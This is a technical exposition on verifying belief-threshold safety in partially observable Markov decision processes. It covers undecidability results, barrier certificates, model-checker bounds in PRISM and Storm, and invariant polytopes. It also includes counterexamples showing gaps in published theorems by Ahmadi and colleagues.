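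Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) face the same obstacle with robot swarms in *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*. The share of robots in each cell of a grid evolves like a belief without observations. In their example, 90% of the swarm must reach a goal while no more than 10% is ever in a group of narrow cells. Even for a Markov chain with one initial distribution, deciding whether the probability of a state ever equals exactly ¼ is as hard as the Skolem Problem. Akshay and colleagues therefore search only for proofs of a restricted form, so the search may fail on a correct policy.

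With one action and one observation, though, the problem is hard only when a limiting distribution puts probability exactly λ on U. The distribution of a finite Markov chain approaches either a single limit or a repeating cycle of limits. If any of these limits puts more than λ on U, the system is unsafe. If all of them put less than λ on U, checking a finite number of steps is enough. A slight change to λ avoids the case of exact equality.

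Informative observations make the fixed-policy problem undecidable as well, and changing λ slightly does not make it decidable. Any probabilistic automaton can be converted into a POMDP that draws a letter at random at each step, moves according to that letter's matrix and shows the letter to the agent. The state includes the latest letter so that the sensor can report it. This POMDP has one action and therefore one policy, but the belief threshold must hold after every observation sequence, which means after every string of letters. Rote's automata with seven states and four letters become POMDPs with 28 states, one action and four observations, and no algorithm solves the fixed-policy problem for all of them.

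For these same POMDPs, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is easy to compute, because the states form a Markov chain and the probability can be found by solving a system of linear equations. Ahmadi and colleagues remark that fixed-policy verification over a finite state space reduces to such a system. This is true for the probability of reaching a state under a policy with finite memory, but not for the belief threshold, which has to hold even after extremely unlikely observation sequences.

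### Cases that an algorithm can always settle

At λ = 0, the no-policy problem is a graph search. The graph has an arrow from s to s′ if some action can move the state from s to s′. The system is safe exactly when no path leads from a state with positive initial probability to a state in U. Observations make no difference because the belief threshold then requires only that the state never be in U.

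With a policy, λ = 0 is manageable if the policy depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. The set of possible states is the belief's support. After action a and observation z, a state s′ is in the new support if some state in the old support can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z. A POMDP with n states has at most 2^n − 1 supports, so under the policy the support moves through a finite graph. The machine has three supports: surely OK, surely faulty, and uncertain. If it starts surely OK and the operator always repairs, it stays that way and is safe at λ = 0. One run makes the support uncertain, which is a violation. Supports are not enough to check a threshold such as 0.65, because beliefs of 0.001 and 0.999 in a fault have the same support.

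The fixed-policy problem can be undecidable even at λ = 0 if the policy depends on the exact belief. For example, one of the 28-state POMDPs can be given an extra action that leads straight to a new unsafe state, with a policy that takes this action only if the belief in the old unsafe states exceeds 1/7. Whether the agent ever takes the action is the same undecidable question as before. The no-policy check finds a violation at once, because the new action is available from the start. The fixed-policy problem is therefore not always easier than the no-policy problem.

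Restricting how the hidden state can move also helps in some cases. *When is Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (2018) classifies automata by their ambiguity, the number of state paths by which a string can lead to acceptance. If the machine has no alarm and the operator only runs it, a fault after t runs was either present at the start or arose at one of the t steps, so there are t + 1 paths. When the number of paths grows at most polynomially with the string's length, an algorithm can solve the version of the emptiness problem that leaves a gap between the two answers. The exact version stays undecidable even when the growth is linear. Alternating runs and repairs makes the number of paths grow exponentially, so the result does not cover the machine with both actions.

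*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for POMDPs in which every visit to a state has a positive probability of revealing that state to the agent. When this happens, the belief moves to a corner of the simplex. The algorithm approximates the highest achievable probability of reaching a target in at most exponential time. For general POMDPs, even this approximation is undecidable. In a revealing POMDP, the agent can act so that within a fixed number of steps, with at least a fixed probability, it learns that it has reached the target or can no longer reach it. The probability that it has learned neither shrinks geometrically over time, so a long enough finite horizon approximates the highest achievable probability to any desired accuracy. The result also covers more complex objectives, including staying safe forever.

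Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, extend this to average reward over unlimited time. They note that such models arise in practice when a sensor sometimes reports nothing but gives the exact value whenever it does report.

These algorithms find good policies and approximate probabilities. In a revealing POMDP, the value of the belief threshold λ hardly matters. An observation that reveals an unsafe state raises the belief in U to 1, as the machine's perfect alarm does, so for every λ below 1 the no-policy check is the same graph search as for λ = 0.

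### Which problem to pose

The no-policy problem is the right one when the verifier cannot examine the source of the actions or when that source will change, as with a human operator or a learning system that engineers keep retraining. A "safe" answer remains valid through every such change as long as the model stays correct. However, the check also covers behaviour that no sensible agent would show, such as running a machine repeatedly while its alarm sounds, so many useful systems will fail it.

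The fixed-policy problem suits a finished policy that will run exactly as written, because its answer applies only to that policy. For example, if the operator raises the belief limit for running the machine from 0.2 to 0.45, the policy runs the machine at a belief of 0.404, and a second alarm raises the belief to 0.776.

When a no-policy check fails, the violating sequence is worth examining before giving up on a general guarantee, because restricting the actions may be enough to exclude it. For example, the operator could be allowed to repair the machine at any time but run it only when p is at most 0.2. By the earlier calculation, p is then at most 14/23 after a run and at most 0.308 after a repair. Every policy that obeys this rule is therefore safe at λ = 0.65, including one that repairs the machine more often than necessary.

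## Checking safety when any action may be taken

No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether it stays safe over an unlimited number of steps when any action may be taken, but several partial checks can prove many systems safe. These checks differ greatly in how much computation they need, so it makes sense to start with the one that needs the least, which covers only one step ahead.

### A bound from a single step

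Fix an action a and an observation z. For each state s, let m(s) be the probability of receiving z after taking a in s, and let u(s) be the new belief in U if the agent was certain of s beforehand. From any belief b, the update gives

b′(U) = Σ b(s) m(s) u(s) / Σ b(s) m(s), with both sums over all states s.

This is a weighted average of the values u(s), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. We can therefore find β, the highest belief in U that any step can produce, by trying every state, action and possible observation. If β and the initial belief in U are both at most λ, the system is safe for all time under every policy. A POMDP with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 observations needs at most 200,000 updates, which a computer can do quickly.

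A faulty machine that keeps running stays faulty, so u(faulty) = 1 and the bound is β = 1, which rules nothing out. The bound is accurate here, because four runs from p = 0.05, each followed by an alarm, raise the belief to 0.404, 0.776, 0.941 and 0.986, and more alarms can take it past any threshold below 1. In general, β is 1 whenever some action and observation can leave the agent certain that the state is unsafe. This happens if the system can get stuck in an unsafe state or if the sensor can identify one. The bound can also be 1 for a safe system, because it covers states that the agent can never reach. Deleting those states first takes little computation.

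The bound becomes informative if every action has some chance of leaving the unsafe state. Suppose the machine restarts itself while running, which clears an existing fault with probability 0.5. The predicted fault probability after a run is then q = 0.1 + 0.4p instead of 0.1 + 0.9p, and everything else stays the same. Running a machine that is certainly faulty and hearing an alarm gives a belief of 0.8, and no other case gives more than 0.308. The self-restarting machine is therefore safe at λ = 0.8 under every policy.

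That figure is too high, because the belief never gets to 1 and so never makes the step from 1 to 0.8. A sharper test asks whether the acceptable set, the beliefs with b(U) ≤ λ, is invariant. This set has finitely many corners. Each corner is either a certain safe state or a mixture that puts λ on one unsafe state and 1 − λ on one safe state. Since the update maps segments to segments, checking these corners is enough. For the self-restarting machine, the worst corner is p = λ, and a run with an alarm takes it to

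(0.4 + 1.6λ) / (1.3 + 1.2λ).

This is at most λ when λ is at least about 0.716, so the machine is safe at λ = 0.72. The threshold can't be lower, because repeated runs with alarms bring the belief arbitrarily close to 0.716.

With more states, the acceptable set may fail the test even though the system is safe. Suppose a machine goes from good to worn to broken. A belief with all its weight on "worn" is acceptable because it has none on "broken", but the next run may push the weight on "broken" above the threshold. If the reachable beliefs never put much weight on "worn", the system is safe, but proving it requires a smaller invariant set that excludes beliefs with too much weight on "worn".

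### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes such a boundary with a function. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed the idea in control theory, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. There, the certificate is a function of the system's state whose zero level set separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set. The approach resembles Lyapunov's method, which proves that a system is stable by finding a quantity, often something like energy, that falls along every trajectory. Both methods prove a property of all trajectories without computing any of them.

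Ahmadi and colleagues apply this to beliefs. For a fixed time τ, their certificate is a function B(t, b) of time and belief that meets three conditions:

- B(0, b) < 0 for every possible initial belief b.
- B(τ, b) > 0 for every belief b with b(U) > λ.
- B(t, f_a(b, z)) ≤ B(t − 1, b) for every time t from 1 to τ, every belief b, every action a and every observation z that can follow.

If such a function exists, no sequence of actions and observations leads from an initial belief to a forbidden belief at time τ. The proof takes one line. Along any sequence, the third condition gives

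B(τ, b_τ) ≤ B(τ − 1, b_{τ−1}) ≤ … ≤ B(0, b₀) < 0,

whereas a forbidden b_τ would make the left side positive.

The original machine, without restarts, has such a certificate for τ = 2 and λ = 0.8. Write g(p) = (0.4 + 3.6p)/(1.3 + 2.7p) for the belief after a run and an alarm, which is the highest belief that one step from p can produce. Then set

B(2, p) = p − 0.8, B(1, p) = g(p) − 0.8 and B(0, p) = g(g(p)) − 0.8.

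The function cannot increase along any run, since each step leads to a belief of at most g(p) and g is increasing. At the start it equals 0.776 − 0.8 = −0.024, so the machine is safe at time 2. The same function proves safety at time 2 for every initial belief below about 0.074, where B(0, p) is negative. For τ = 3 no certificate exists, since three alarms raise the belief to 0.941.

This certificate records the worst belief that can still arise in the remaining steps. Every safe system has a certificate in this sense, because we can set B to 1 at beliefs from which some sequence leads to a violation at time τ, and to −1 everywhere else. But computing this function takes as much work as listing the sequences, so the method saves effort only if a simpler function also meets the conditions. Failing to find one does not prove the system unsafe.

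The theorem guarantees safety only at time τ. To guarantee it at earlier times too, B(t, b) must be positive on the forbidden beliefs at every t. For unlimited time, B can depend on b alone. It must then be negative at the start and positive on the forbidden region, and it must not increase under any action or observation.

All these conditions ensure safety under every observation sequence, however improbable. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* also develops a version that bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. One such bound is the initial value of a non-negative function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and whose average over the next step never exceeds its present value. For a defect that is either present from the start or never appears, b(U)/λ is such a function, so the probability that b(U) ever exceeds λ is at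 most b₀(U)/λ.

### Why strict decrease is impossible

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a theorem for enclosing the whole reachable belief set. It uses a function V and the set 𝒱 of beliefs with V(b) ≤ 1. If 𝒱 contains b₀ and

V(f_a(b, z)) < V(b) for every b in 𝒱, every action a and every observation z,

then every reachable belief lies in 𝒱. The implication is true, but no continuous function satisfies the condition. The belief simplex is closed and bounded, so a continuous V has a lowest value somewhere on it. The belief b* where V is lowest lies in 𝒱, because V is at most 1 at b₀ and no higher at b*. The condition then requires the next belief to have a value below the lowest one. The machine shows the same conflict more directly. If the operator is certain that it is OK and repairs it, the belief stays at 0, so V(0) would have to be less than V(0).

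The journal version by Ahmadi and colleagues still has the strict inequality. It adds that V is only "Lyapunov-like", since V need not be zero at one point and positive elsewhere, but this does not remove the contradiction. A Lyapunov function avoids the contradiction because it does not have to decrease at the resting point.

Enclosing the reachable set requires only that no step leaves 𝒱:

if V(b) ≤ 1, then V(f_a(b, z)) ≤ 1 for every action a and every possible observation z.

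Under this condition, V may rise and fall inside 𝒱 as long as it never exceeds 1. If 𝒱 also contains b₀ and no forbidden belief, the system is safe for all time. For the self-restarting machine, V(p) = p/0.72 meets these conditions, and 𝒱 is the interval from 0 to 0.72.

Replacing "<" with "≤" would also make the original theorem sound, but much less useful than the invariance condition. Suppose that V is continuous and never rises on 𝒱 for the self-restarting machine. Repeatedly running the machine and observing an alarm brings any belief towards 0.716, so V is at its minimum over 𝒱 there. Repeatedly repairing it and observing quiet brings any belief towards 0, so V is also at its minimum at 0. Starting from 0, repeated runs with alarms take the belief through 0.308, 0.535, 0.647 and infinitely many further values. V starts at its minimum and cannot rise, so it has the same value at all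 of these beliefs. A polynomial in p with the same value at infinitely many points is constant, and a constant V cannot enclose a region smaller than the whole simplex.

The same argument rules out a polynomial barrier certificate for unlimited time, even though this machine is safe at λ = 0.72. This matters in practice because Ahmadi and colleagues search for polynomial certificates. The argument relies on repeating an action forever, so it does not apply to a certificate that depends on time and covers a fixed τ. For unlimited time, searching for an invariant set directly is better.

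### Dividing the work by action

A POMDP with many actions imposes many conditions on a single function, so Ahmadi and colleagues propose searching for a separate certificate B_a for each action, in parallel. Each B_a must be negative at the start and positive on the forbidden region at τ. It must also satisfy

B_a(t, f_{a′}(b, z)) ≤ B_a(t − 1, b) for every pair of actions a and a′.

The divided version requires that no B_a rise under any action, so each B_a already meets all the conditions of the original theorem and is a complete proof by itself. The others are redundant, which defeats the purpose of dividing the certificate. The overall certificate in the paper, a weighted average of the B_a, proves nothing more. For the machine, the original theorem has four of these non-increase conditions at each time step, one for each pair of action and observation. The divided version has eight,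 in two groups of four, and either group would be enough.

Requiring each certificate B_a to meet its conditions only under its own action would let us check each action separately, but the result would be unsound. For example, if the guard on a press is initially down, an operator who only ever lifts the guard is safe, and so is one who only ever starts the press. Each action therefore has its own certificate, yet lifting the guard and then starting the press causes an injury.

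The corresponding theorem for reachable sets also covers every pair of actions and requires the same strict decrease, which is impossible. If the invariance condition replaced that requirement, using several functions would have some value. Each function's set would contain the reachable beliefs, so the intersection of the sets would too, and it may be smaller than any one of them.

The forbidden region can be soundly split instead. If every function satisfies the start and no-rise conditions under all actions, it is enough that at least one function is positive at each forbidden belief. The 2018 paper by Ahmadi and colleagues describes this for a system with both a safety and a performance requirement, where the maximum of two certificates rules out both kinds of violation, but then uses a weighted average of the two. An average can be negative at a belief that violates only one requirement,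 so it is not necessarily a valid certificate for the combined region. The two proofs can be kept separate without any loss.

### How model checkers treat a missing policy

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that compute the probability of an event in a model with random outcomes and free choices. They can also verify a POMDP without a given policy. The requirement they check usually bounds the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state, rather than limiting the belief after every observation sequence.

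Norman, Parker and Zou added this kind of check to the model checker PRISM in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* (2017). They define verification as proving that a property holds for every policy that bases its actions on the history of actions and observations. Bork, Junges and colleagues point out in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) that ordinary verification also covers policies that see the hidden state. This makes it far too pessimistic when the danger is that someone will guess a secret, such as the hidden code in the game Mastermind, because a player who can see the code wins at once.

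A tool that considers only memoryless policies can report a bound that is too low. In a nine-state example from Bork and colleagues, the best memoryless policy reaches the target state with probability 0.578. Changing its behaviour only at the first step and after two of the observations raises this to 0.639, and some policy achieves 0.65.

Let V(b) now be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from belief b. The tools explore beliefs step by step from b₀, but there may be infinitely many, so they have to replace some with something simpler. A proof of safety requires that each replacement never understates the risk, and two methods ensure this.

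One way to get an upper bound on the maximum probability of reaching a bad state is to stop exploring beliefs early. When the tool stops at a belief b, it assigns b the sum, over all states s, of b(s) times the highest probability of reaching a bad state from s with full observation, which is easy to compute. Extra information cannot reduce the maximum probability of reaching a bad state, so the assigned value is never too low.

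The other approach is to discretise, keeping a grid of beliefs and writing every other belief as a weighted average of nearby grid points. Bork and colleagues prove that V is convex, so V(b) is at most the same weighted average of the values at those points. This approximation also gives the agent information it would not really have, because it learns which of the grid beliefs applies.

Suppose an intruder has one attempt to open a safe that has four equally likely codes, so the true probability of success is 0.25. A cut-off before the attempt gives an upper bound of 1, because someone who knows the code always succeeds, but exploring one more step gives the exact answer. PRISM's grid contains the beliefs whose entries are multiples of 1/M, where M is the resolution. At M = 2, PRISM replaces the uniform belief with an even mixture of two beliefs, each split between two codes, so the bound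 is 0.5. At M = 3 the bound is 1/3, and at M = 4 it is exact because the uniform belief is on the grid. At M = 5 it rises to 0.4, because the uniform belief is no longer on the grid and each nearby grid point puts 2/5 on one code. Norman and colleagues warn that a finer grid can give a worse bound, although the bounds converge as M increases.

Fine grids are also large. If 20 states produce the same observation, the grid over them at resolution 10 has about 20 million points.

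The tools obtain a lower bound by building one policy and computing its probability of reaching a bad state. If the upper bound is within the permitted limit, every policy is safe. If the lower bound exceeds the limit, the tool has found a policy that breaks it. If the limit lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive and the tool must refine its approximation, without knowing in advance how much refinement will be enough. In one example from Norman and colleagues, a robot in a maze senses only the walls around it, and the tool bounds the lowest expected number of moves to a target. The bounds are 4.87 and 5.31 with 74 grid points, and both are 5.31 with 501 points.

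### From PRISM to Storm

Bork and colleagues combine cut-offs with grids in another model checker, Storm. Their program starts with a coarse approximation and repeatedly improves it by exploring beliefs it had cut off, refining the grid for some observations and recalculating which grid points stand in for a belief. It creates only the grid points it needs. On a network-scheduling model at resolution 4, it took about 2 seconds, compared with 503 seconds for PRISM, though its bound was slightly looser.

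Their experiments include these highest probabilities of reaching a target:

| Model | States | Policy sees the state | Policy sees only observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repudiation protocol | 125 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Crypt, smaller version | 1,972 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Crypt, larger version | about 70,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refuelling, smaller version | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Refuelling, larger version | 470 | 0.99 | between 0.45 and 0.58 |

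The calculation is the same for the refuelling models, although their target is a destination rather than a danger. For the non-repudiation security protocol, a limit of 0.2 would fail if the policy could observe everything, but would pass once the tool accounts for what the policy can observe.

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The larger Crypt model has only finitely many reachable beliefs, and Storm explored them all in about 8 seconds. On the same model, the combined method, with a half-hour limit, proved only that the probability is at most 0.94. The larger refuelling model has fewer than 500 states but infinitely many reachable beliefs, and the gap between its lower and upper bounds remains large. Bork and colleagues found that finite reachable belief sets are quite common, so it is worth checking for one first.

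Complete exploration also answers the belief-threshold question, since one can inspect b(U) at every reachable belief. Discretisation is unreliable for this question because the probability of entering a forbidden region of beliefs is not convex, unlike the probability of reaching a bad state, so the grid can understate the risk. For example, with λ = 0.4, a belief of 0.5 in a fault is certainly a violation, but replacing it with an even mixture of the beliefs 0 and 1 would give a violation probability of only 0.5.

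Storm still includes the method. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on a children's board game in which players pick fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides which fruit they pick or whether the raven moves, and one face lets them choose. In the POMDP version, the players see which kinds of fruit remain but not how many pieces. The model has 22,469 states and 546 observations. Storm's upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of winning agree at 0.63135. Full observation gives the same probability, because players can count the fruit as they pick it.

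Volk and colleagues then change the game so that someone steals a random amount of fruit before it starts, and players can no longer work out how much is left by counting. The highest probability of winning is 0.66574 for players who see the trees and 0.65986 for players who do not. If winning were the unsafe event, every policy that relies on observations would meet a limit of 0.66, but the fully observable check would reject that limit. The more precise check takes considerably more computing time.

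### When the demand is too strong

If β exceeds λ, or if a search finds no certificate, the check has failed but the system may still be safe. An action-observation sequence that leads to a forbidden belief, or a policy whose probability of harm exceeds the limit, proves that the system is not safe under every policy. Even then, requiring every policy to be safe may be too strict.

Running the machine at every step is the policy with the highest risk of a fault. Under this policy, the probability that a fault has existed at some point is 0.231 after two steps, so it exceeds a limit of 0.2 for any mission longer than one step. A better alarm would not help, because the machine runs whether or not the alarm sounds. If a designer wants the check to account for a sensor that helps the operator avoid faults, the check has to include a rule for how the operator responds to it.

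Requiring safety under every policy is much more reasonable when an adversary chooses the policy. Bork and colleagues mention surveillance problems, such as finding how likely an intruder is to reach a location with critical information. The defender cannot assume that the intruder will follow any particular plan, and so has to consider the worst policy. Better concealment can also improve the result. In the safe example, hiding the code lowers the intruder's best chance from 1 to 0.25.

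## Checking safety under a fixed policy

When the policy is fixed, the verifier only has to consider the action the policy takes at each belief that might arise. How easily it can determine that action depends on how the designer stored the policy.

### Policy regions and controller chains

An alpha-vector policy takes the action attached to the vector αᵢ at every belief b where

(αᵢ − αⱼ) · b ≥ 0 for every other vector αⱼ.

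Each inequality is linear in b, so together they define a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. With three states, the policy divides the triangle of beliefs into polygons. The rule "run the machine if p is at most 0.2, otherwise repair it" is safe at λ = 0.65. It corresponds to the vectors (10, 0) for run and (8, 8) for repair, which have equal dot products with b at p = 0.2.

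Two vectors may have the same action, so a policy can have more regions than actions. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the number of regions depends on the method that produced the policy. Neighbouring regions share a boundary, and a verifier should check both actions there, because a rounding error may determine which one the agent takes.

A finite-state controller never consults the belief, so it has no regions. Instead, it turns the POMDP into a Markov chain on pairs (s, n) of a hidden state and a memory state. Hudák and colleagues write out this chain for models in which the state determines the observation z. The probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

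η(n′ | n, z) Σ δ(a | n, z) T(s, a, s′), with the sum over all actions a,

where δ gives the controller's probability of choosing each action and η gives its probability of moving to each memory state. A noisy sensor also fits this form if we add the latest reading to the state.

Let x(s, n) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the pair (s, n). It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from the pair to an unsafe state. For every other pair, x(s, n) is the average of x over the next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per pair, and the system is solvable in polynomial time.

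Suppose the operator runs the machine after a quiet reading and repairs it after an alarm. For a working machine, let x be the probability of ever having a fault if the last reading was quiet, and y the same probability if it was an alarm. Then

x = 0.1 + 0.9(0.8x + 0.2y) and y = 0.8x + 0.2y.

The solution is x = y = 1, so a fault will eventually occur. Similar equations show that the first fault comes after 12.25 steps on average if the last reading was quiet, and that the machine is faulty 10% of the time in the long run.

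These figures don't show whether the belief in a fault stays below a threshold, because the chain merges all histories that end in the same pair. In the long run, the machine is faulty after 30.8% of alarms, but this is an average over many different beliefs. If the operator starts from p = 0.05 and hears two alarms, the belief is 0.404 after the first, which follows a run, and 0.144 after the second, which follows a repair. With a threshold of λ = 0.35, the average is low enough, but the belief exceeds the threshold at the first alarm. The equations would be enough if only finitely many beliefs were reachable and each had its own memory state. In general, infinitely many beliefs are reachable, and no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the belief stays below the threshold, even when there is only one possible policy.

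### Testing a polytope by its corners

Sometimes a verifier can still prove safety for all time by finding an invariant set. For an alpha-vector policy, a convex polytope P is a convenient candidate. The test has three steps:

1. Intersect P with each policy region and list the corners of each intersection.
2. Update each corner with that region's action and every observation that can follow.
3. Check that every updated corner is in P.

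If the updated corners of every intersection lie in P, then P is invariant. This is because the update takes any belief in an intersection to a weighted average of that intersection's updated corners, and P contains this average because P is convex. If P also contains the initial belief and no forbidden belief, the system is safe for all time.

For the machine, let P be the interval from 0 to 0.61. The policy cuts it at 0.2, which gives four corners to check:

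| Action | Corner | After an alarm | After quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0 | 0.308 | 0.027 |
| run | 0.2 | 0.609 | 0.089 |
| repair | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| repair | 0.61 | 0.206 | 0.016 |

All eight results are between 0 and 0.61, so the policy is safe at λ = 0.61 and every higher threshold. The same interval would fail a check without a fixed policy, because a run from 0.61 followed by an alarm leads to 0.881.

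The interval from 0 to 0.6 fails because the corner 0.2 goes to 0.609. A failure like this doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, since the agent may never reach the corner. But this policy is unsafe at λ = 0.6, because twelve alarms in a row take the belief from 0.05 to 0.6002. Finding such sequences, for instance by searching backwards from the forbidden region, is a separate task.

One way to find P is to grow it from the initial belief. For the machine, a run from 0.05 leads to 0.041 or 0.404, so the first candidate is the interval between them. Cutting it at 0.2 and updating the corners gives beliefs as low as 0.005 and as high as 0.609. The interval between those two values passes the test, so the search ends. For other systems, the polytope may never stop growing, or may spread into the forbidden region even though no reachable belief lies there.

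Polytopes in many dimensions can have a huge number of corners. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners. Fortunately, the test can use faces instead. Since the entries of a belief sum to 1, we can write each face as c · b ≥ 0 for some vector c. The limit p ≤ 0.61, for example, has c = (0.61, −0.39). Rescaling a vector by a positive number does not change the sign of its inner product with c, so the new belief satisfies the inequality exactly when

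c · M(a, z)b ≥ 0.

The expression no longer contains a division, so it is linear. For each region, observation and face, the verifier solves a linear program to minimise the expression over the part of P in that region. If no minimum is negative, P is invariant. For a run followed by an alarm, the expression is 0.0786 − 0.3906p, which is non-negative up to p = 0.2012. The operator could therefore raise the limit for running the machine from 0.2 to 0.201 and still pass the test, but not to 0.202.

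For a finite-state controller, the test uses a separate polytope for each memory state, and the corners of each polytope must map into the polytope of the next memory state. For the operator who runs the machine after quiet and repairs it after an alarm, we can use the intervals from 0 to 0.05 after quiet and from 0 to 0.405 after an alarm. A run from the first interval leads to at most 0.404 if the alarm sounds and 0.041 if it doesn't. A repair from the second leads to at most 0.144 if the alarm sounds and 0.010 if it doesn't. These values all stay within the matching intervals, so the controller is safe at λ = 0.41 if it starts from p = 0.05 with a run. We could not show this with the linear equations.

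A single convex set is sometimes not enough to prove that a safe policy is safe. Suppose that observations carry no information and the policy has three regions. When p is below 0.2, the policy's action sets the belief to 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.3 it sets the belief to 1, and above 0.3 it sets the belief to 0.1. Starting from 0.1, the belief alternates between 0.1 and 0.4 forever. But any interval that contains both values also contains 0.25, from which the belief goes to 1. A proof of safety for this policy therefore needs a set that contains 0.1 and 0.4 but leaves out the region between 0.2 and 0.3. A verifier can describe such a set by giving each region its own polytope or function.

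### A published theorem with a missing condition

In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi and colleagues propose dividing a barrier certificate by policy region in this way. Their theorem concerns safety at a fixed time τ and uses functions B₁, …, B_m, one per region. If aᵢ is the action in region i, the conditions are:

- Bᵢ(τ, b) > 0 for every forbidden belief b in region i.
- Bᵢ(0, b₀) < 0 for every i, where b₀ is the initial belief.
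- Bᵢ(t, f_{aᵢ}(b, z)) ≤ Bᵢ(t − 1, b) for every time t from 1 to τ, every belief b in region i and every observation z.

The theorem's conditions do not imply its conclusion that the belief in the unsafe states is at most λ at time τ. The third condition compares the values of Bᵢ before and after a step, but the step may take the belief into another region j. From then on, only Bⱼ can show that the belief avoids the forbidden region, and no condition relates Bⱼ to Bᵢ.

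A two-state example shows that the theorem is false. Let p be the belief in the unsafe state, and let the observations carry no information. Action 1 makes the state unsafe with probability 0.6, whatever it was before, so it sets p to 0.6. Action 2 makes the state unsafe with certainty, so it sets p to 1. The policy takes action 1 when p is below 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. Let the initial belief be 0.1, with λ = 0.9 and τ = 2, and choose

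B₁(t, p) = −1 and B₂(t, p) = 0.1 − (p − 1)(p − 0.5).

These functions meet all the conditions:

- Region 1 contains no forbidden belief. In region 2, where p is between 0.5 and 1, the product (p − 1)(p − 0.5) is never positive, so B₂ is at least 0.1.
- At the initial belief, B₁ = −1 and B₂ = 0.1 − 0.36 = −0.26.
- B₁ is constant, so it cannot rise. Action 2 takes every belief in region 2 to p = 1, where B₂ equals 0.1, its lowest value in that region.

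Yet the belief goes from 0.1 to 0.6 and then to 1, so it exceeds λ at time 2. The first step crosses from region 1 into region 2, and the value of the relevant function jumps from B₁ = −1 to B₂ = 0.14.

In their proof, Ahmadi and colleagues combine the functions into a weighted average and claim that this average satisfies the conditions of the basic barrier theorem. They add up the third condition over all regions at the same belief, although each region's condition holds only inside that region. In the example, the average with equal weights rises from −0.63 to −0.43 at the first step. It is also negative at p = 1, a forbidden belief, where it should be positive. The problem is that the method can accept unsafe systems, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues write that combining the functions may make it conservative, which would mean that it sometimes rejects safe ones. The 2020 journal version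 repeats the theorem and the proof.

The paper's theorem on enclosing the reachable beliefs under a policy has a similar gap. It uses one function Vᵢ per region, and its conclusion is that every reachable belief lies in the union of the sets where Vᵢ(b) ≤ 1. Read literally, the theorem requires the initial belief to be in every region's set, which is impossible with two or more non-overlapping regions. If we require this only for the region that contains the initial belief, the theorem is false. In the example, V₁(p) = 1 − p and V₂(p) = 2 meet the remaining conditions, so the theorem would wrongly imply that the belief stays below 0.5 forever.

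### Linking the regions

The repair is to compare the function for the old region with the function for the new one. Suppose that:

- Bᵢ(0, b) < 0 for every initial belief b in region i.
- Bᵢ(τ, b) > 0 for every forbidden belief b in region i.
- Bⱼ(t, f_{aᵢ}(b, z)) ≤ Bᵢ(t − 1, b) for every time t from 1 to τ, every belief b in region i and every observation z that can follow, where j is the region that contains the new belief.

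Then no forbidden belief is reachable at time τ. For the proof, write i(t) for the region that contains the belief at time t. Along any possible sequence of observations, the third condition gives

B_{i(τ)}(τ, b_τ) ≤ B_{i(τ−1)}(τ − 1, b_{τ−1}) ≤ … ≤ B_{i(0)}(0, b₀) < 0.

If b_τ were forbidden, the left side would be positive, which is a contradiction.

Together, the functions act as a single barrier certificate that may be discontinuous at the boundaries between regions. The first condition is also weaker than in the published theorem, since each function needs to be negative only at initial beliefs in its own region. In the example, the corrected conditions would require B₂ to be negative at time 1 when p = 0.6, and therefore also at time 2 when p = 1. But B₂ has to be positive there, so no choice of functions can satisfy the conditions.

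Under an alpha-vector policy, the new belief is in region j exactly when (αⱼ − αₖ) · M(aᵢ, z)b ≥ 0 for every other vector αₖ, apart from ties. These inequalities are linear in b, so the beliefs in region i that move to region j after observation z form a polytope. The verifier has to check the third condition only on that polytope, and can skip the check if the polytope is empty.

For unlimited time, the functions should not depend on t. As with arbitrary actions, requiring that their values never rise would rule out polynomial certificates, even for the operator who runs the machine up to p = 0.2. It is better to require only that the sign be preserved:

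if Bᵢ(b) ≤ 0, then Bⱼ(f_{aᵢ}(b, z)) ≤ 0.

The function p − 0.61 satisfies this in both regions. For the policy that alternates between 0.1 and 0.4, the function can be −1 below 0.2, 1 between 0.2 and 0.3, and p − 0.5 above 0.3, which proves that the belief never exceeds 0.5.

Dividing the certificate was meant to let the verifier search for each function independently, but linking the functions prevents this. Fixing a set Eᵢ of permitted entry beliefs for each region in advance can recover some independence. Each Bᵢ must then be at most 0 on Eᵢ. A step from a belief where Bᵢ is at most 0 must either stay in the region and keep Bᵢ at most 0, or land in the entry set of another region. A separate computer can check each region, but the method works only if the entry sets are suitable. For the machine, suitable entry sets are the beliefs from 0 to 0.2 for run and those above 0.2 and up to 0.61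 for repair.

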